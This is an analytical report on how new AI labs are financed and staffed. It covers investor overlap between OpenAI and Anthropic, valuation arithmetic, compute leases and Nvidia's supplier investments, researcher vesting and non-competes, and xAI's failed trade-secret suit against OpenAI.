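The investors Garfinkle interviewed disagreed about whether this was reasonable. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures said it defeated the purpose of a board, because the other directors could no longer decide when to sell the company. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures defended it as a fix for a familiar problem, in which investors gain a board seat with each round until they outnumber the founders. Garfinkle noted that investors will ask for more ordinary terms in later rounds if a company's performance is mediocre.

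Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings said such terms sometimes only formalize control the founder already has. OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 supports his view, since directors with full legal control could not make the staff stay. Founders can also keep control as a lab grows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic's founders will largely run it indefinitely through a special class of share, even though it has raised $141 billion.

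### Investors who back rivals

Venture firms used to back one company in each new field. A firm would buy a large stake and take a board seat, as Accel did at Facebook, where it owned 11.4% when the company went public. A director sees the company's plans, so a founder has reason to worry if the director's firm also owns part of a competitor.

In October 2024, while it was raising $6.6 billion, OpenAI asked investors not to fund five companies (Hu, Tong and Cai, 2024, *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI*). Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence were spin-outs from OpenAI. The others were Musk's xAI and two companies that make AI search tools, Perplexity and Glean. Three people told the Financial Times, in a report excerpted by OODA Loop, that OpenAI had made clear it expected an exclusive arrangement. But The Information reported that investors had no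 contractual duty to comply and faced no penalty, and one who had put in a large sum said OpenAI's objection alone would not stop them.

Altman has denied under oath that OpenAI made investment conditional on not backing rivals. According to his declaration, quoted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), OpenAI told investors with continuing access to its confidential information that it would end that access if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors. Musk and xAI had asked the court to forbid the alleged boycott. The judge refused, in part because xAI relied mainly on news articles and could not produce a statement from any investor. xAI had also raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's backers.

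The ruling did not settle what OpenAI told investors. The accounts are partly compatible, since OpenAI could have asked for loyalty without making it a condition while threatening to cut off information. Losing that information could still deter a firm that wanted to follow OpenAI closely.

OpenAI did not get lasting exclusivity from its investors. Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported in February that Sequoia, an OpenAI investor since 2021, was expected to invest in Anthropic. Altimeter, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, was also expected to invest. The Philadelphia Inquirer found from PitchBook data that at least 95 investors held shares in both companies by September. That is about two-fifths of OpenAI's roughly 230 investors, although some of the 95 bought their shares second-hand from employees or earlier investors and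 may have no inside access.

The overlap extends to the newer labs, as Sequoia has also invested in Safe Superintelligence and Flapping Airplanes. In *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, Mascarenhas compares backing rival labs to buying an index fund. This helps a new lab, because a firm that already owns part of OpenAI can still invest in it. But the founder has to decide how much to tell an investor whose larger holding may be in a competitor.

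Investors' public reasons for backing neolabs deserve some skepticism. A firm with stakes in several labs gains on paper whenever one of them raises money at a higher price. Firms also fear missing out on a winner, which has little to do with whether the price is fair. Karan Mehandru of Madrona Venture Group told The Philadelphia Inquirer that few large funds want to say they "missed both" OpenAI and Anthropic.

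### Are the prices defensible?

The Financial Times' Lex column criticized these investments under the title "No product, no problem". Robin Wigglesworth, also of the Financial Times and quoted by Future Nexus, objected that investors had put $2 billion into Thinking Machines with "no disclosed product, financials or business strategy" and kept no control. The investor Howard Marks, cited by Etzioni, calls this "lottery-ticket thinking", in which people back a company that will almost certainly fail because they dream of an enormous payoff.

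An investor who values Thinking Machines at $12 billion may already expect it to fail nine times out of ten, so a high chance of failure does not by itself make the price wrong. The more serious objection is that a lab that sells nothing can go from one funding round to the next without giving outsiders any reason to revise their estimate of its chance of success, whereas a company with customers produces evidence every quarter.

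Investors answer that they spread their money across several labs. Radical expects most neolabs to fall short of the frontier, but argues that one success could pay for all the failures. Etzioni tested this on the twelve labs in his analysis, which had a combined valuation of about $127 billion. Assuming investors want ten times their money and one winner has to supply all of it, he found that the winner must be worth about $1.3 trillion.

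Ten times is a demanding average return, though a natural target for a single successful bet. Etzioni also left out dilution. With M = 3 and d = 0.4, one winner worth $635 billion would be enough. If the winner would be worth $2 trillion, as Anthropic may be, the group needs only about a one-in-three chance of producing it, which is a more reasonable bet than "lottery ticket" suggests. This estimate is somewhat too favorable to the investors, because Etzioni counted the open-weight developer Reflection AI at $8 billion, while FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* reports a March round at $25 billion before the new money.

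Spreading bets lowers the risk of ending up with nothing, but it does not raise the average return. If all twelve labs cost too much, buying all twelve makes a loss more certain. Spreading bets also works best when the bets fail for unrelated reasons. Etzioni cites a Bentley University study of 319 biotech listings from 1997 to 2016, which together created over $100 billion for shareholders although more than half failed. The failure of one company's cancer drug has little bearing on whether another company's heart drug will work. Neolabs, however, could all fail if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stay ahead.

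FutureSearch, a forecasting company, thinks this is the likely outcome. Its argument is based on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do still better research. The existing leaders have far more compute and capital than any neolab, so if this process starts soon, it will start with them. Their AI would then widen the lead faster than newcomers could close it. By this argument, a neolab can win only if progress slows for ten years or more, or if other methods replace today's. FutureSearch concludes that people who fund neolabs "do not believe in recursive self-improvement". It describes their position as a bet on a narrow range of futures, but does not call it illogical.

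The conclusion about what investors believe is too strong. Suppose an investor sees a 50% chance that self-improvement puts the leaders out of reach, in which case no neolab can succeed. For Thinking Machines to have the 6% overall chance it needed at X = $1 trillion, its chance in the other half of cases must be 12%. Someone who takes self-improvement seriously could still think the lab's chance is that high. Investors like Sequoia also own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay off if the leaders pull away. Their neolab shares are a hedge in case the leaders don't.

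But if AI progress slows enough for newcomers to catch up, AI companies may also be worth less than they are now expected to be, which lowers X. Labs that aim to automate research, such as Discovery Loop, are in the most awkward position, because their backers have to believe both that self-improvement will work and that the labs with the most compute won't achieve it first. Self-improvement is also Anthropic's core business plan, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the company's filing.

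Neolab backers often argue that these labs are taking different research routes. Radical's examples include AMI Labs, which wants models that learn from video and sensor data to predict what an environment will do next; Ineffable Intelligence, which wants agents that learn by trial and error in simulators; and Core Automation, which wants models that keep learning after release. If text-trained models stop improving, the leading labs will have used much of their compute on the wrong approach.

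For this to support a high price, the new method has to work, and the leading labs have to be slow to copy it. OpenAI's early history is a fair precedent, because it bet on training ever larger transformers, a type of neural network invented at Google, before most others thought size would be enough. Anthropic is a poor precedent, because its founders shared OpenAI's belief in scale. The success that did most to raise X therefore came from a lab that used the same approach as the one its founders had left.

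Flapping Airplanes' plan depends less on winning the race. Co-founder Asher Spector expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of chips and data, and the company intends to sell other AI developers its methods for using less of both, Stanciuc reported. Such a supplier would probably have a higher p than a lab trying to overtake OpenAI, but a lower X.

The remaining defence is that somebody will buy the lab if it fails. Butler assumed that Microsoft would pay "one or two billion" to hire Murati's team, which would let investors recover their money through the liquidation preference. A 50% chance of getting exactly their money back adds 0.5 to the average multiple. An investor who wants an average multiple of 3 then needs 2.5 from success, which lowers the required p at X = $1 trillion only from 6% to 5%. The protection matters more if investors accept a lower return because of it. With M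 = 2, the required p falls to 3%.

Radical, which has reason to be optimistic, warns that there are few likely buyers and that regulators are looking harder at these deals. It adds that some deal structures limit what investors receive. In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company hires a start-up's leaders and pays to license its technology without buying the company, so the sale that would trigger a liquidation preference may never happen. Each funding round also increases the amount needed to repay all investors. If Thinking Machines raises the $5 billion to $6 billion it was seeking in September 2026 and spends it, a buyer would have to pay at least $7 billion to repay them. Murati could also reject the offer if she kept the control described in 2025.

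## Computing power as the largest cost and as a form of investment

A frontier lab spends more on compute than on anything else. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on it in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Its operating profit that quarter was $974 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so compute made up a little over half of its operating costs. Unlike a lab without a product, Anthropic can pay for its compute largely from sales.

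### Training runs, experiments and gigawatts

The most expensive training run known by July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. These figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's costs and inputs, and are charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. A lab with $2 billion could pay for several such runs, but it would first have to work out what to train.

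AI developers spend more on the experiments and other research behind their models than on the final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, training data generated by other models, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 23% and 12% of research compute.

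If a new lab spent an entire $2 billion round on research compute and split it as OpenAI did, it would have about $190 million for final runs, or about $450 million with MiniMax's split. Latecomers may need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders' publications and from the behaviour of their models. Denain and Wu consider this unproven, since Z.ai is also a latecomer and split its spending much as OpenAI did. A lab trying a new method has less to copy, so OpenAI's split is probably the better guide for Safe Superintelligence.

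Large buyers of compute often measure it in gigawatts, the electrical power the equipment draws. One gigawatt would supply around a million American homes. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In its underlying model, Epoch AI puts the owner's full annual cost at $8.5 billion, which is about equal to the $38 billion spread over five years plus annual operating costs.

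Other estimates run from $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. The brokerage Bernstein gave the lower figure, and the higher is the top of a range that Nvidia gave investors in 2025, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein thought Nvidia was counting future, more expensive chips. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, Foxconn has estimated up to $47 billion for a site filled with Vera Rubin systems, the Nvidia generation that Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence have both chosen. The figure also depends on which power is counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but nearer $30 billion per gigawatt for the whole facility, because cooling and other overheads use some of the electricity.

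| Cost | Amount | $1 billion covers | $2 billion covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | $0.5 billion | 2 years | 4 years |
| All OpenAI's research compute, 2024 | $5 billion | 73 days | 146 days |
| Anthropic's research compute, first half of 2026 | $9.7 billion | 19 days | 37 days |
| One gigawatt for a year, at the owner's cost | $8.5 billion | 43 days | 86 days |
| Building one gigawatt | $38 billion | 2.6% | 5.3% |

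The $9.7 billion figure for Anthropic comes from Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and may be too high, possibly because it includes some spending other than research. Kahn lists a further $2.4 billion for serving customers, which would bring compute spending for the half-year to $12.1 billion. If the second quarter cost $5.6 billion, the first would have cost $6.5 billion, even though first-quarter revenue was less than half of second-quarter revenue.

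### Renting by the month

A new lab can rent computing power. The best-documented lease belongs to Reflection AI, which two former DeepMind researchers founded. Since 1 July 2026 it has been due to pay SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, $150 million a month for Nvidia chips in the Colossus 2 data centre, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). The lease runs through 2029, and 42 months at that rate come to $6.3 billion, the total given in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* (Curry, 2026). Curry gives May 2029 as the end date, but 35 months would cost only $5.25 billion.

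Reflection's rent for computing power is $1.8 billion a year. FutureSearch puts the company's total fundraising at about $4.6 billion, which would cover the rent for just over two and a half years if the company spent it on nothing else. But Reflection also has about 230 people to pay and has surely spent some of the money already. At the same rent, a $2 billion round would last 13 months and a $1 billion round less than seven.

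Either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice after the first three months, so Reflection is not committed to the full $6.3 billion and can leave if its next funding round fails. If notice cannot be given during those first three months, the firm obligation was about six months' rent, or $900 million.

SpaceX can also end its deal with Reflection, and it has its own uses for the chips. Its stock-market prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month and with the same 90-day exit. If SpaceX needed chips back, it would lose far less income by ending Reflection's contract than Anthropic's. Ninety days might be enough for Reflection to finish a training run already under way, but it would then need to find another supplier in a tight market.

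### Reserving capacity for years

Under a long-term cloud contract, the lab commits to buying capacity for several years. This gives it more certainty than Reflection has, and usually a lower price, because the cloud company can plan its construction around the order. In April 2025 Google Cloud agreed to supply Safe Superintelligence with TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Thinking Machines also uses Google Cloud, and FutureSearch describes an expansion of that deal, for reinforcement learning, as worth "single-digit billions". That means at least $1 billion and less than $10 billion, compared with the company's $2 billion seed round. Neither lab has published how long its contract lasts, what it pays, or whether it must pay for capacity it doesn't use.

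Anthropic's results illustrate the financial risk of reserving too little computing capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5 billion on short-term compute, about half its total compute spending for the quarter if Epoch AI's estimate of nearly $10 billion covers the same costs. Rijo links this short-term spending to Anthropic's swing from profit to an operating loss of $567 million.

Reserving too much computing power is also dangerous. Kahn points out that Anthropic owes much of its long-term cloud spending whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little notice. A lab with no customers is at even greater risk, because it has to meet a fixed payment next year with money it may not yet have raised.

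The cloud companies also compete with the labs they supply. Google trains its own frontier models, and Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. Google has also bought shares in some of the neolabs it supplies. FutureSearch lists it as both an investor and a cloud provider for David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop.

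### When the chip maker invests

In a supplier investment, a chip maker or cloud company invests in a lab that then buys its chips or services. Nvidia has made such investments in both of the best-known neolabs founded by former OpenAI staff.

In return for Nvidia's March 2026 investment, Thinking Machines agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia gave early 2027 as the target. Thinking Machines will buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware under the deal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026). The Financial Times, cited by The Next Web (2026), valued the supply deal at tens of billions of dollars.

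In July Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence. In its announcement, Nvidia (2026) gave no amount but promised a tenfold increase in the lab's compute. According to eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had committed $5 billion.

Suppose Nvidia pays the full $5 billion in cash for new shares, and Safe Superintelligence spends all of it renting Vera Rubin systems from a data-centre operator that bought them from Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that servers account for about 60% of a data centre's total cost, so roughly $3 billion of the rent pays for servers, and much of that reaches Nvidia as revenue. The other $2 billion covers buildings, cooling, electricity and the operator's profit. Nvidia has then paid out $5 billion, taken in up to $3 billion in sales, and still owns its shares in the lab. Only part of the $3 billion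 is profit, because Nvidia also has to pay the companies that make its chips and memory.

Nvidia records the shares it buys in AI labs as an asset, so buying them does not reduce its profit, while it counts chip sales to the same labs as revenue.

An investment can also lead to chip sales less directly. Nvidia invested $800 million in Reflection, enough to cover a little over five months of Reflection's lease with SpaceX. SpaceX had already bought the chips, so Nvidia gains no immediate sale, but SpaceX is more likely to order again if it has paying customers.

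The most explicit example of investment tied to computing power was a letter of intent between Nvidia and OpenAI in September 2025. Nvidia (2025) said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI deployed each of at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That is up to $10 billion per gigawatt, about a fifth of what Nvidia said a gigawatt cost, so OpenAI would have had to find the rest elsewhere.

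Thinking Machines has the same problem with less funding. At Foxconn's price, its gigawatt would cost more than twenty times its seed round. One year's use would cost $8.5 billion, more than the $5 billion to $6 billion it was trying to raise in September 2026. Unless Nvidia's undisclosed stake is very large, most of the money will have to come from later rounds, customers or a data-centre operator willing to borrow against the lab's promise to pay. FutureSearch's median forecast for the lab at the end of 2028 is 0.9 gigawatts, with a range of 0.15 to 1.8. Its median for Safe Superintelligence is 0.29 gigawatts. At the owner's cost, $5 billion would pay for about two years of that capacity.

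### Scarce chips or inflated demand

The best reason for a lab to accept such a deal is that cash alone may not get it the chips. Anthropic told investors that the market for compute is "intensely competitive", and Safe Superintelligence, which has about 50 people, must bid against Anthropic for it. Sutskever said his lab had research worth scaling up and that "a big NVIDIA computer will let us do so".

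Nvidia says it invested in Safe Superintelligence after getting access to the lab's research, which hardly anyone else has seen. The investment is modest evidence that the research is promising, though Nvidia had another reason to invest, since it expected to sell chips to the lab.

Critics worry that such deals make demand look stronger than it is. If Nvidia's own money pays for some of its sales, those sales are a poor guide to what customers would buy without help. Banks and power companies may invest to meet demand that disappears when Nvidia stops investing. If a lab failed, Nvidia would lose money on its shares in the lab as well as the lab's orders.

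How much these investments inflate demand for chips depends on whether chips are scarce. If they are, Nvidia could have sold Safe Superintelligence's systems to another buyer, so the investment changes who gets the chips but barely changes how many Nvidia sells. If chips are plentiful, the investment may create an extra sale, but the lab doesn't need an investor's help to get them. The case for these deals is therefore weaker when the concern about inflated demand is stronger. The $5 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term compute suggests chips were scarce in 2026. The concern is more serious for systems due in 2027 and later, because nobody knows how long the shortage will last.

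Depending on one supplier is also a problem, because software written for one company's chips needs work before it runs well on another's. Anthropic can move its work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but it says the software that makes this possible took "years of significant investment to build". A lab of 50 people would struggle to do the same, and a supplier that knows its customer cannot leave has less reason to offer a good price.

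A lab that sells shares to a chip maker does not have to buy only that company's chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, supplied it and bought its products, and it has kept several suppliers. Anthropic is only a partial guide, however, because it had large revenue and several companies competing to supply it. Neither Nvidia announcement mentions exclusivity, though Sutskever called his lab's choice of Nvidia's Vera Rubin a "big bet".

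### The leaders' commitments

Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for compute, in its filing of 2 November 2026. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this total, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Most of the rest is due from 2031 to 2045.

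Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total, almost a quarter, depends on contractual conditions or comes with a right to terminate. That leaves about $680 billion in firm commitments. Earlier totals were much lower. In September, Reuters had seen a confidential draft with at least $518 billion of spending over a decade, most of it impossible to cancel, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Some of the increase comes from new agreements, including $125.2 billion in rent for data centres that Anthropic will control more directly. Some of it is probably because the totals include different things, since Fortune published figures of up to $567 billion and up to $750 billion from the same prospectus on the same day.

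The $70.7 billion due within a year is about $5.9 billion a month, roughly what all the labs in the earlier funding table together raised in 2026 in closed rounds of known size. It also slightly exceeds four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, so the company needs to keep growing to cover it. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans for a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat nine times out of ten. He said the company risks losing customers to competitors if it buys too little compute, and being unable to pay for it if it buys too much.

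Suppliers also help to finance Anthropic. Forlini lists potential financing for Anthropic's infrastructure of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. The sums circulating between suppliers and labs are therefore much larger for frontier labs than for neolabs.

OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025.

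### Did the well-known founders run out of money?

In November 2025, Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* argued that star founders, including Sutskever, Murati and Yann LeCun, would struggle to compete with companies like OpenAI and Google. According to the article, frontier AI requires huge amounts of compute, access to data and a tolerance for long losses, and even the smartest approach would fail without billions of dollars in infrastructure. It added that promising start-ups without enough resources might sell themselves to the larger companies.

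None of those three founders is known to have sold their company or to have run out of cash in 2026. LeCun's AMI Labs closed a round of about $1 billion in March, and Nvidia invested in Sutskever's company in July. Murati came closest to running out of cash, since her attempt to raise money at a $50 billion valuation failed at about the time Axios published its article, but Nvidia invested in her company within four months.

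Axios underestimated how willing a chip supplier would be to fund its future customers, but its broader point about the cost of competing has held up better. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, by Epoch AI's figures, so a $2 billion round would have covered more than four and a half years of spending at that rate. In the third quarter of 2026, the same amount would have covered less than three weeks. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

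The leading labs have been able to finance this growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's case that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier labs' compute. That conclusion does not apply to labs with little or no revenue, because their lenders and landlords have only the next funding round to rely on. The arrival of Thinking Machines' first Vera Rubin systems, which Nvidia expects in early 2027, will test how much risk lenders and landlords will accept.

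## What holds researchers at a lab and what lets them leave

A new lab also needs people who know how to use its chips, and it has to hire most of them away from other labs. If a researcher at an established lab in San Francisco gets an offer from a former colleague's start-up, her employer can't legally stop her from leaving, but it can make leaving expensive.

### The shares she gives up

Suppose a researcher owns vested shares worth $2 million and will receive another $6 million worth over the next three years if she stays. If she resigns now, she forfeits the $6 million, so a start-up hiring her has to match her salary and also offer something she values at more than $6 million. After a year she would forfeit only $4 million, so an employer that wants to keep her has to add to her unvested shares with a retention grant, which she receives only if she stays. A rising share price also increases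 the amount she would forfeit, without a new grant.

Vested shares can also keep a researcher at a lab, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. She may have to wait for a tender offer, like the one OpenAI was arranging when its board removed Altman in November 2023. If only current staff can take part, she has a good reason to stay until the sale is over. Afterwards she has cash to live on while she helps start a company.

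A stock-market listing would let a researcher sell her vested shares on any trading day, once any initial ban on sales by insiders had ended. She would still have to wait for her unvested shares, but she would have more reason to stay for them, since she could sell them as soon as they vested. A listing should therefore make leaving easier for long-serving employees, whose shares have mostly vested, and harder for recent recruits. In *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, Kahn and Goldman (2026) noted in January that both OpenAI and Anthropic had talked of listing within a year or two. Anthropic has since filed to list.

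Google and Meta, which are publicly traded, have offered some AI researchers large pay packages that vest quickly, in some cases within months. Fast vesting makes an offer hard to refuse, but it gives researchers less reason to stay once all their shares have vested, because they then have no unvested shares to forfeit by leaving.

An employer could instead pay a bonus upfront and demand it back if the researcher resigns. According to the legal-technology site Vaquill, a law that California's governor approved in September 2026 forbids employment contracts that make a worker pay a debt, penalty or fee when the job ends. It applies to contracts signed from January 2027. If it covers signing bonuses, labs will have more reason to rely on vesting.

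### Non-competes in California and London

In a non-compete agreement, an employee promises not to work for a competitor, or start one, for some time after leaving. Such a promise is unenforceable against a researcher in San Francisco. *Section 16600* of the California Code (2024) voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions. For employment contracts, this holds "no matter how narrowly tailored" the clause is, so limiting it to three months or two named rivals would not make it enforceable.

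The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023) extended the state's ban on noncompete clauses to contracts signed elsewhere. An employer that tries to enforce a void clause commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue for damages and recover legal fees. The legislature acted partly because California employers were still asking staff to sign clauses they could not enforce. A void clause can still deter someone who doesn't know it is void or doesn't want to pay a lawyer to find out.

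John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, used this freedom twice in about six months. He left for Anthropic in August 2024 and had joined Thinking Machines, another competing lab, by the time it launched in February 2025.

Non-competes make it harder for Google DeepMind researchers in London to leave for a rival. Former employees told Business Insider that people working on the Gemini models often face six-month non-competes and that senior researchers may face a year, according to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*. Some spend that time on garden leave, during which DeepMind pays their full salary but does not let them work elsewhere. Google said that its contracts are in line with the market and that it uses non-competes selectively.

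Nando de Freitas, who used to work at DeepMind, complained publicly about the non-competes and the long notice periods. Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* quotes him advising researchers, "don't sign these contracts". Even on full pay, a year is a long time to be out of a field where a leading lab's spending on compute can quadruple in that time.

Moving to California might not free a DeepMind researcher from a noncompete clause. A 2023 California law treats such clauses as unenforceable wherever they were signed, but DeepMind could sue in England, where a judge would have little reason to follow it.

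These clauses appear to delay departures more than they prevent them. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs* (2026) reports data from the research company Zeki on researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over twelve months. Anthropic hired 25% of them, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%, so at least 60% went to direct competitors. Former DeepMind staff also co-founded four labs in the earlier funding table. Some of these people may have worked in California, where the clauses have no force, so the figures are weaker evidence about London than they seem.

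Zeki also counted how many people each lab hired for every one who left. DeepMind's ratio had fallen from about 12 to about 2, while the 2025 figures were 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. The ratio depends heavily on growth, so Anthropic's high figure doesn't necessarily mean it is far better at keeping people. Suppose two labs are equally good at keeping staff, and each starts the year with 100 researchers and loses five. If one doubles in size, it has to hire 105 people, a ratio of 21 to 1. If the other grows by 5%, it hires ten, a ratio of 2 to 1.

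A contract can keep researchers from joining a rival for a year without making them want to stay, so DeepMind's falling ratio may still reflect a real loss of appeal. Zeki's researchers noted that the fall coincided with tighter rules on what staff could publish, and suggested that these rules had weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

The British government is considering reform of non-competes, and in November 2025 it published several options, including a complete ban. Mondaq's *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses* describes another option, which would ban them below a salary threshold and limit them to three months above it. One possible threshold was £125,140, according to Global Workplace Insider's *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses* (2025). In February 2026 Britain's competition authority, the CMA,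 backed a ban for lower earners and a time limit for everyone else.

Senior AI researchers probably earn more than the threshold, so the time limit would matter more to them than the ban. A three-month limit would cut a year-long non-compete by three-quarters, but on its own it would not stop an employer from writing a longer notice period into the contract, which would have much the same effect.

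### The abandoned federal ban

Outside California, US rules on non-competes vary by state. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, tried to replace these rules with a nationwide ban on almost all non-competes. A federal court in Texas blocked the ban that August, two weeks before it was due to take effect. In September 2025 the commissioners voted 3–1 to drop their appeals, and on 12 February 2026 the FTC (2026) removed the ban from the federal code.

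*Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) calls the illegality of the Federal Trade Commission's noncompete ban "patently obvious" and says the commission will pursue abusive agreements one company at a time. It cites a case against a pet-memorial business.

Members of Congress have since proposed their own laws. Congressman Scott Peters' *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements* (2026) announced a bill that would restrict non-competes except in certain cases. *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push* (McGreevy, 2026) describes a second bill, which covers only people who earn less than $100,000 a year and so would apply to hardly any researcher a frontier lab would compete for. The failure of the federal ban changed little for OpenAI, Anthropic, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, which all have their headquarters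 in California.

Officials disagree about how much non-competes hold back new companies. California's legislature cited research associating non-competes with lower wages, less innovation and fewer new firms. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it adopted its ban on non-competes, predicted that the ban would lead to more than 8,500 additional start-ups a year. Ferguson cited fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak's argument that the evidence did not support the ban.

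Neither the association nor the forecast is much evidence about AI labs. Places that enforce non-competes differ from California in many other ways, and Khan's figure covers every industry. San Francisco also has the investors, the parent labs and a large pool of researchers, so section 16600 alone can't explain the number of spin-outs there. The law has a clearer effect on how quickly a team can leave and regroup. A team in San Francisco can resign on Friday and start work together on Monday, while a similar team in London might have to wait until the last member's restriction ends.

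### What she may take with her

After the researcher in San Francisco resigns, she can take her skills and experience to the start-up, but not her old lab's trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Source code usually qualifies, and the mix of data used to train a successful model might too.

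Under the U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings* section on trade secrets, a court can order a researcher not to misuse a secret but cannot stop her from taking a job. Any conditions it places on the job must rest on evidence that she threatens to misuse a secret, and "not merely on the information the person knows". An owner who wins can recover its losses and the other side's gains, and if the misuse was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that sum in addition. An owner who sues in bad faith may have to pay the other side's legal fees.

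In many places, a former employer can argue that someone whose new job is similar enough to the old one will inevitably use its secrets. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, explains that California's courts reject this argument because it would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete. Possessing a secret is not misuse there either. To win against the new employer, the former employer has to prove that the new employer acquired, disclosed or used the secret.

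So the researcher can start her new job while remembering exactly how her old lab prepared its training data. If that method is a trade secret, she breaks the law by reproducing it for the start-up, but her old lab would struggle to find out. Tishler notes that a company can discover the theft of a customer list when a competitor starts calling its customers. An outsider can't easily tell whether a language model depends on a stolen method, and courts have not relaxed their requirements to allow for this.

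Musk's xAI ran into these limits when it sued OpenAI. According to xAI, eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025. In August xAI sued one of them, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its chatbot Grok. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers. xAI also alleged that several of the departing employees had exchanged messages with the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted app.

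OpenAI (2025) denied any part in the copying. xAI suspected that a link the recruiter had sent Li led to a cloud storage site, and noted that Li allegedly copied code the next day. OpenAI answered that the link opened a folder of documents about pay and benefits, and that Li could not upload anything to it. It also pointed out that, by xAI's own account, Fraiture had deleted the code from his laptop while he still worked at xAI.

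In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit because, even if xAI's allegations were true, they described what employees had done before joining OpenAI and nothing that OpenAI itself had done. xAI filed a new version in March, now arguing that OpenAI had tried to obtain secrets by asking Li about his past projects and working out where he would fit best.

Lin dismissed that version on 15 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she considered such questions a routine part of hiring. She wrote that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she dismissed the case with prejudice, which prevents xAI from filing the same claims again, and said it would be "futile" to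 continue. xAI is not known to have appealed.

xAI's early victory over Li had made its case against OpenAI harder. A temporary court order barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its confidential information. The federal statute seems to allow this because the order was a temporary condition tied to copied files, not a ban based on what Li knew. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer. As Tishler observes, Li never worked at OpenAI, so xAI had no basis for claiming that OpenAI had used his files.

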